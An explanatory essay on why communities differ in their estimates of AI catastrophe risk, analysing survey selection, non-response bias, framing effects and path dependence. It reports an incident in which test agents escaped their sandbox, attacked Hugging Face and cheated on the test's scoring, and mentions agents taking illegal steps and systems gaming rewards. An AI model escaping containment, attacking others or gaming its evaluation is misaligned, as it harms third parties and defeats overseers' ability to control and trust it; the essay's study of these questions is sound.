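# How information sources and community membership shape people's views on AI risk

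## What do different communities believe about AI risk, and why might they differ?

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People also use the phrase for nearer harms, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs, but informed people disagree most about catastrophe. Their estimates of its probability range from close to zero to close to certainty. These estimates also cluster by community, and people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe usually give higher ones than people who publish on machine-learning methods.

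Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, sorts the feared scenarios into those where people use very capable AI as a weapon and those where people lose control of it. People could lose control of AI even if it has no malice, because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes take dangerous or illegal steps toward goals that people gave them. A Los Angeles Times explainer, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), extends this worry to far more capable systems, which might disrupt power and water supplies or take over weapons if they misread or ignored their instructions. The most extreme outcome people fear is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Optimists reply that companies test and monitor these systems, that even a very strong AI would need people to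 build and run things in the physical world, and that most earlier doomsday scenarios, such as the Y2K bug, came to nothing because people fixed the problems as they appeared.

### A number called p(doom)

Many people in the debate state a personal probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, which they call their p(doom). The term developed on internet forums and reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Scribner collected other figures that week. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess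 and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three estimates of AI risk by researchers with a background in the big laboratories. Hubinger puts the risk at 10% over the next ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates the technology or coordinates a slowdown. Because the estimates cover different periods and assume different conditions, comparing the percentages alone reveals little about who is most worried.

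Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, puts his p(doom) at 10% to 20% and calls all such figures gut feeling. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that swapping estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation, and points out that the usual way to test a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, works badly when the forecast is everyone's death. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor are harsher in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no validated model or method supports the numbers, and that the habit of quoting them belongs to one particular view of AI safety, which centres on superintelligence and extinction. If they are right about the habit, people who state a p(doom) publicly are an unrepresentative sample of views on AI risk.

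### Who the groups are

Machine-learning researchers are people who publish or work on AI methods, whatever they think of the risks. They meet at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML and mostly work on making systems perform better. Some worry about where that work leads. Hinton warned about AI's risks when he left Google in 2023, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

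The AI safety community consists of people whose main professional or intellectual focus is preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Much of its early thinking came from outside computer science departments. Arguments about superhuman AI go back to online forums in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the most to popularise the danger, at first expected such an AI to be friendly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject into academia at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 to 2024. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned philosophical worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its own reward. It also stresses the role of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most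 good and that came to treat existential risk as a moral priority. Many members of the AI safety community have ties to that movement or to rationalist forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss how to reason better.

AI ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and effects on workers. Their field grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Engineering-minded critics respond that a demand for "justice" is hard to turn into a change in how models are trained.

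Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote with whom across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections bridging the two. They call this pattern homophily, which strictly means the tendency of people to form ties with others who already resemble them. Co-authorship records can't show whether two authors were alike before they met or grew alike by working together. The split is also not clean, since 51% of the authors in the network had published work with vocabulary from both camps.

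Superforecasters are generalists who need not have any connection to AI. Researchers select them for their accuracy on past questions, mostly short-term ones. This practice grew out of Philip Tetlock's work on expert judgement. Harford recounts that Tetlock noticed pundits made vague predictions and rarely had to answer for them, so he asked for predictions about measurable events with dates. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a panel called LEAP, in which superforecasters and experts answer the same questions.

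The general public can sound more alarmed than any of these groups. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53% figure can't be converted into a p(doom), because "somewhat likely" might mean one chance in ten to one respondent and six in ten to another.

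These communities overlap. Hubinger is both a machine-learning researcher and a member of the safety community. AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Any comparison of "AI experts" with "AI safety people" therefore includes some people on both sides.

### The 2026 summit survey

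The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more, and none of the answers was below 5%.

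*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who had published at leading AI venues also gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question in 2023, which matches the least worried of the 59. The gap between the two groups has since narrowed but not closed. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reports a median of 10% from a December 2024 survey of researchers.

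Grace and colleagues' question was about future advances in AI, but the summit question named no cause. One attendee commented that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of today's kind existed.

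Once the results were online, readers criticised the sample. One pointed out that people who think the risk is small don't become leaders of organisations that fight it, so the average was bound to be high. The reader thought beliefs about timing were probably skewed in the same way, though less strongly, because someone who expects human-level AI to be very far off has less reason to build a career on it. Few self-described AI ethicists would attend a summit on existential security, either. The organisers had conceded much of this in their write-up, which called the respondents self-selected and noted that asking for consent to publish had filtered the answers a second time.

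Another critic thought the choice of attendees was only part of the problem. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, pointed them to memos by leading proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then announced what the field's leaders believe. The reply was that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This dispute was mostly about spending priorities, where the critic suspected the memos had promoted one particular cause, and less about the 25%.

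The 25% figure is not necessarily too high, because the summit's invitation list may have left out people with high estimates as well as people with low ones. The groups that critics listed as outside the summit's core circle included academic machine learning, but also the campaigners of PauseAI and the people around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's own figure is above 95%. One attendee estimated that about half of the groups the critics listed were decently represented.

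### Four explanations for the gap

The typical summit attendee and the typical published AI researcher may estimate AI risk differently because of who joins each group, how the group influences its members, what information they have, or how their views were measured. These causes can all operate at once, and each has different implications for whose estimate to trust.

Selection occurs when people with certain views are more likely to join a group, stay in it or answer a survey. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview project by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade recorded 22 interviews about the dangers of superintelligence and has released 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several interviewees speak openly of human extinction. Palisade found its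 subjects through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, as Palisade admits. The views in the interviews therefore mostly reflect how Palisade recruited, and they are weak evidence that laboratory staff in general expect extinction.

Members of a community can hold similar views because of who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Where this selection explains a gap between groups, a group's average view is weak evidence about the risk, because it depends heavily on who joined. Individual members' reasons, or a sample from a wider population, are more informative. The same applies to sceptical groups. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone is unlikely to spend a career making it more capable, and if Coxon was more worried than his colleagues, his resignation lowered the average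 worry among those who stayed.

Influence means that a group or source changes the views of people exposed to it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes this happening to him in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had usually worried about climate change instead. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal and announced a move into AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute, and Gowers decided he should think harder about AI risk. At a conference dinner, another mathematician, Jessica Wang, gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI would cause human extinction. Gowers had avoided the book, partly because he feared the obligations it might create. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than the reviews had suggested. He remains very uncertain,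 but now thinks his old objections are the kind that make people who have studied the question roll their eyes.

To the extent that influence explains the gap, the number of people who hold a view overstates the evidence for it. Fifty-nine people who had talked one another into an estimate of 25% would provide far fewer than 59 independent judgements. The same applies to a department where everyone has picked up the idea that the topic is silly. A sound argument that spreads through a group does make its members better guides, whereas deference, which is adopting a view because trusted people hold it, only reproduces those people's estimate, good or bad.

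Gowers's essay also contains an example of people having different information. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that outside investigators found some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Gowers had not read about the incident in detail when he began writing, so he did not know about its more disturbing aspects. Two equally careful people could give different estimates of AI risk because only one of them knew those details, even if group loyalty played no part.

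If communities disagree mainly because they have different information, trust should go to whoever knows more about the question at hand, and that may not always be the same community. A machine-learning researcher may know why a particular failure is easy to fix, and a safety researcher may know the standard reply to a common objection. This explanation is also easier to check than the others. Once both sides have the same facts and arguments, their estimates should move closer together, and if they don't, missing information probably wasn't the main cause.

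Two groups that agree about AI risk can still give different estimates if they are asked in different ways. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which researchers varied how they asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some other improbable events as examples. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training might reduce this effect among AI researchers, but they don't rule it out. A gap caused by the questions is no reason to trust one group over the other. Avoiding the problem requires asking everyone the same question in the same form, which nobody did for the 25% and 5% figures.

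Experts can disagree widely about AI risk even when they answer the same question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it is that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, some called the risk low, others said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, and the highest figures, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Everyone had the same definition, so wording is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Worried mathematicians may have been drawn to the same university, one of the three may have persuaded the other two, or all three may have read something that most of the other 47 had not. Knowing what each of them thought before they became colleagues would help distinguish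 these explanations.

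## Do surveys of AI experts measure opinion, or who answers and what is asked?

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave the same short questionnaire to four groups of people who knew something about AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes one group as participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom were critical of large claims about progress. Another group had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, and wanted the field to return to that goal. The other two were a Greek professional association of AI researchers and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then divide 100% among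 five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
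| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

The conference-goers thought existential catastrophe about three times as likely as the Greek researchers and the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical groups, although they also say that most people at the artificial general intelligence conferences did technical work. The more worried groups had also attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking, and they were much more likely to answer. Those differences fit the numbers as well as the one between theoretical and technical groups does.

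The pooled figure of 18% depends heavily on who replied. People from the artificial general intelligence conferences made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group's mean by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, would lower the figure to about 12%.

Even the 12% figure depends on the assumption that, within each group, people who didn't answer held similar views to those who did. If their views differed, the survey has non-response bias. Müller and Bostrom had reason to worry about this because Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for criticizing AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

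To learn what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level machines earlier than their group's average, and the conference participant gave a date later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected such machines later, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to be confident. The comparison also covered only dates, not catastrophe. The 25 who still didn't answer presumably included those whose views were closest to Dreyfus's.

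### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger series of surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. For the 2023 survey, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, rather than picking experts by reputation or recruiting them at its own events. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered.

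AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from deciding whether they answered. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Müller and Bostrom's letter, by contrast, had said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle includes the word "Dangers". AI Impacts also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment should attract people who don't care much about the subject, whom a survey on the future of AI would otherwise miss.

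Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question. The broad version, which asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, produced the 5% median. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. The third version, which named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, had a median of 10%.

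The 10% median for the loss-of-control question looks odd next to the 5% for the broad question, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But medians exaggerate the inconsistency. People like round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of respondents answer 10% or more. On the broad question 47% did so, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control question, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

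The median of 10% from December 2024 needs the same caution. It comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose results came out only in September 2026. If the wording matched the broad version of 2023, the median doubled from 5% to 10% in a little over a year. But the 2023 median would also have been 10% if another three or four respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives it as 16.2% for 2023, and SMARTmania gives it as 18% for 2024, from 1,489 answers to the extinction question. Only about a tenth of the people contacted in 2024 replied, so the newer figures are also more exposed to non-response bias.

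### Why some researchers refused

Some people who declined to take the 2023 survey have explained why. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He believed that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see money go to careful analysis of each risk.

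Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less email or strongly want to be heard, and who therefore tend to be more junior. She also objected that the six venues from which participants were drawn did not include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish only at those conferences were never invited, so their absence isn't due to non-response.

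Dietterich's refusal is more worrying for a survey of AI risk than Mitchell's, because it followed directly from his opinion. Mitchell's matters only if busy or senior people hold different views from the rest. People who do answer may also disapprove of the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

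Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to only one of the questions on catastrophe. That question asked every respondent to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and then to estimate how likely various long-run outcomes would be. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. The three versions of the extinction question didn't include this assumption, and their medians were no lower. So the assumption probably didn't produce the headline figure, although respondents may still have had it in mind when they later answered the extinction question.

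### What Grace's checks can detect

Grace reported in 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that hardly anyone quit the survey on reaching the questions about extinction. Some critics had suspected that sceptics did so in annoyance. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and even the most skipped question was answered by 90% of those who saw it. Grace also calculates that the median answer on extinction would still be 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question.

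These numbers leave out anyone who opened the survey but never answered a question. In 2023, 492 people did this, about 15% of everyone who opened it. Grace points out that they could see only the first three pages and that only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left before reaching it. Their answers could still have changed the results a little. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If all 492 had answered less than 5%, that share would fall to 49% and the median to just below 5%. That is an extreme assumption, since some of them were surely just busy.

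The vague invitation should have stopped people from choosing to answer because of the topic, unless they recognised the survey or the people behind it. Grace tried different logos in 2022, including those of Oxford and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and response rates hardly changed, though she concedes that this was not a careful experiment. She also notes that the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown. But a vague invitation works less well each time a team repeats a survey. Dietterich compared the 2023 questions with those from previous years, so he at least knew what kind of survey it was.

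The team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to learn who was less likely to respond. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, which supports Mitchell's guess about senior people.

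The answers the survey did receive suggest that these imbalances did little to distort the results. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents from industry and academia both gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Highly cited authors were about as likely as everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America, so a fuller response from Asia would probably have made the results more alarming. The team could not look up the opinions of people who hadn't answered. Among male academics in Europe, for example, those who were worried may have been more likely to reply, and a comparison of sex, region and employer would not reveal this.

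Members of the AI safety community were probably more likely to reply, as Grace acknowledges, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Grace reasons that they made up at most 10.3% of respondents, the share who said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest", because anyone in that community would presumably choose that answer. But measuring how overrepresented they were would also require knowing their share of the whole field. Researchers can also be worried about AI without having made the subject a particular interest.

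Grace's best check excludes the enthusiasts by looking only at people who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so activists flooding the survey can't explain the headline figure. Also, 55% of the respondents who got the question said that concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, which would be an unlikely result from a sample full of worried people.

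This check is less reassuring about what the 5% means. The respondents least likely to have taken the survey because of its topic also have the least basis for a number, and some may have typed 5% just to express "unlikely, but not impossible". Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. Their extra thought may have made them better judges, but they may also have thought more about it because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

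In 2024 Grace added a link through which people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve used it. Two of them didn't want such research to lead to campaigns to slow AI down or to attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Both seem likely to have given low estimates. Because only twelve people volunteered reasons, we can't tell how common this motive is, but Dietterich was not the only person who had it.

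### How wrong could the answers be?

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more. If we take 40% as the figure and 15% as the response rate for simplicity, the respondents who gave at least 10% make up 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.40). The true share of everyone invited could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 85% who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, to 91%, if all of them would have. The survey can't narrow that range without an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

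Neither extreme is plausible, so it's more useful to ask how much more likely worried researchers were to reply. Suppose 250 of 1,000 invited researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If these worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as the others, at 24% versus 12%, the survey receives 60 answers from the worried and 90 from the others. The worried then make up 40% of respondents, although they are only 25% of those invited.

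The general rule is to divide the odds among respondents by the ratio of the two response rates:

true odds = observed odds ÷ (response rate of the worried ÷ response rate of the others)

If 40% of respondents are worried, the odds are 2 to 3. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, the odds among all the researchers surveyed would be half that, or 1 to 3, and the true share would be 25%. If they were half as likely to reply, the odds would double to 4 to 3 and the true share would be 57%.

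For the true share to be as low as 10%, worried researchers would have to be six times as likely to reply. Grace's team measured differences between men and women, regions, employers and levels of seniority, and none reached a factor of two. Response rates did differ more than sixfold in Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 10% in the Greek association to 65% at the artificial general intelligence conferences. But they had announced the survey in person at the Oxford meeting and could reach the Greek researchers only through a mailing list. AI Impacts approached everyone in the same way, paid them and hid the topic, so a sixfold skew is hard to believe in its survey.

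A twofold skew is more plausible, and it would lower the 38–51% range to about 23–34%. A cautious estimate from the 2023 survey is therefore that between about a quarter and a half of researchers who publish at leading AI venues put the risk at 10% or more. This kind of correction would not help with the 2026 summit survey, because its organisers chose the people they asked.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, and about 20% answered. The respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023. The difference might come from the year, the sample or the preceding questions. Whatever the cause, the 5% figure is less reliable than it seems from being repeated, although 2% would still be a large probability for human extinction.

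### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They also think that asking for the probability of extinction leaves people no room to describe AI's risks in their own terms. In the summer of 2024 they therefore asked an open-ended question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

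The UCL team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 complete responses, a little over 4% of those invited. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question about their greatest worry, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam took these results as a clear corrective to media hype about extinction.

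The 3% from UCL and the 5% from AI Impacts measure different things, and neither can be worked out from the other. The 3% is the share of people who named existential risk before anything else, while the 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. Suppose that 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry most about misinformation. The UCL question would produce 0% for existential risk, and the AI Impacts question would produce a median of 5%. If instead three researchers were nearly certain of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the UCL question would produce 3% and the AI Impacts median would be zero.

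When AI Impacts asked a question closer to UCL's, it got similar answers. Some of its 2023 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked well below both. As a group, the respondents whose median estimate of extinction was 5% to 10% thought misinformation deserved more concern than such a catastrophe.

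The UCL team's categories make concern about existential risk look rarer than it would under AI Impacts' definition, which counts permanent disempowerment along with extinction. The team put worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), including the "eventual disempowerment of humans", into separate categories. Adding these to the 3% for existential risk gives at most about 10%, and probably less, because one answer could belong to several categories and some worries about control were not about catastrophe. The combined group would then be close in size to malicious use, the largest single category. The team did combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into one cluster of nearly 25%. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

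Non-response is also a bigger problem for the UCL survey than for the AI Impacts survey. Less than 4% of the people invited answered the question about their greatest worry. Without any assumption about the rest, the true share of those invited who would name existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. AI Impacts emphasizes this and adds that the UCL team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys and does not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Even so, it is implausible that a majority would have named existential risk when only 3% of respondents did, just as it is implausible that only 6% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

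UCL's result is good evidence that most AI researchers don't have extinction in mind when they think about AI's harms, but poor evidence that they consider extinction very unlikely. It also doesn't suggest that they are relaxed about risk in general, since an earlier report on the same data, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

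Survey results on how fast AI should develop can be confusing in a similar way. In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents who were asked said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. In the newer survey that Sandle reports, a majority wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but the two surveys don't measure by how much, because some people may be happy for AI in general to progress quickly while wanting a few companies to slow down at the frontier.

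### One chance in how many?

All of AI Impacts' extinction questions asked for a probability in the ordinary way, which for most people means a percentage. An experiment on college graduates, which Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, casts doubt on this format. Estimates were nearly a million times lower among graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A shift of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

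This is an extreme case of a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or how the answer is entered. One possible explanation is that people find it hard to express tiny probabilities as percentages, so 1% feels like the smallest serious answer. If so, the lower estimates are closer to what they believe. Another is that the lightning example pushed estimates below what people believe by suggesting that the right number was similarly small. The graduates saw the examples and used the new format together, so comparing the groups can't show which change mattered.

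Grace doubts that the problem is serious for her survey. She argues that researchers who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they were all trying to express minuscule chances. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that nobody has shown answers in the "1 in X" form to be more reliable. People who think hard about AI risk should also come across other improbable events and lower their estimates, yet the respondents who had thought about it most gave somewhat higher ones.

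Her point about whole numbers is a good answer to the idea that respondents have a tiny probability in mind but fail to express it. It's weaker against the possibility that many have no probability in mind until someone asks for one. They would then form an answer from cues in the question, and on a scale from 0 to 100, 5 and 10 are natural ways to say "small". The argument based on people who have thought more about the subject is weak because, as Grace and colleagues themselves point out, those people may have been worried to begin with.

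Framing affects AI researchers' forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Asking for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability doubled the expected wait for machines that can do every task, from 17 years to 34. But Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used the same two formats to ask AI researchers and American adults when AI would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the formats.

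By comparison, the three versions of the extinction question gave consistent results, with between 41% and 51% of respondents giving a probability of 10% or more. This suggests that the wording made little difference, but the versions did not test the answer format, where Karger and colleagues found their enormous gap. AI Impacts already assigns its questions at random, so it could settle much of the matter in its next survey by having researchers answer in either percentages or odds, with or without the lightning example. If odds alone lowered the median from 5% to one in several million, the surveys so far would be very weak evidence of how likely AI researchers think extinction is.

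## Does it matter where a person first hears about AI risk?

The wording of a survey question may change someone's estimate of AI risk for a few minutes. Their first source, the person, text, film, course or event that introduced them to the idea, could have a longer effect. Suppose one student first hears about AI risk from a friend who works on AI safety, and another from a lecturer who finds the idea silly. If they still disagree ten years later, there are at least three possible reasons.

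Suppose one student first hears about AI risk from a friend who puts it at 30%, and another from a lecturer who puts it at one in a million. If the students later hold different views, there are three possible explanations. One is anchoring, which happens when people adjust too little from the first figure or picture they meet. Each student may have stayed close to the first number they heard. Another is path dependence, where the first source leads to the next ones. For example, the friend might lend the first student a book that mentions a forum, and the student might soon read little else. The third is selection, since the first student may always have liked speculative arguments and may have made that friend for the same reason.

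Each explanation makes a different prediction. If anchoring is the cause, the students will still disagree after they have all read the same things. If it's path dependence, their views should converge once they have read the same things. If it's selection, swapping their first sources would not have changed their views.

### How one source can steer later reading

A simple model shows how strong path dependence could be. A reader starts with one concerned source and one sceptical source. The chance that the next source is concerned equals the share of concerned sources so far, because authors recommend people they agree with and websites suggest more of the same. That chance is one half at the start, and the expected share of concerned sources in the long run is also one half.

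Suppose the next source happens to be concerned, so the reader now has two concerned sources out of three. The one after that is concerned with probability 2/3, which would make the share 3/4, and sceptical with probability 1/3, which would make it 2/4. The expected share is therefore

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected long-run share stays at two thirds. If that source had been sceptical, the expected share would have been one third. So two readers who started out identical can expect to read very different things for the rest of their lives because of one chance event.

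Individual readers vary a lot around these averages. Of those whose first new source is concerned, a quarter still end up reading mostly sceptical material. Sources read later have less effect. For someone who has already read 50 sources of each kind, one more concerned source raises the expected share of concerned material only from 50% to about 50.5%.

The effect lasts only if people find nearly all their new sources through old ones. Suppose one new source in five instead comes from somewhere unrelated, such as the evening news, and is equally likely to be concerned or sceptical. The expected share then falls from two thirds to about 58% by the hundredth source and keeps drifting towards one half. The model also covers only what people read, and someone can read a lot of concerned material and reject it.

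### Routes into the community

Surveys rarely ask people how they first heard about AI risk. They more often ask how people first came across effective altruism or the rationalist forums, which lead many people to the subject but also attract people with other interests. In 2020 Open Phil, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety work, surveyed people who did or might do work on protecting the long-term future, and sorted 217 of them by how they first encountered such ideas. Their median age at that first encounter was 20. Another person played some part in 36% of cases, or about 26% excluding friends who did little more than recommend something to read. No single person introduced more than two respondents.

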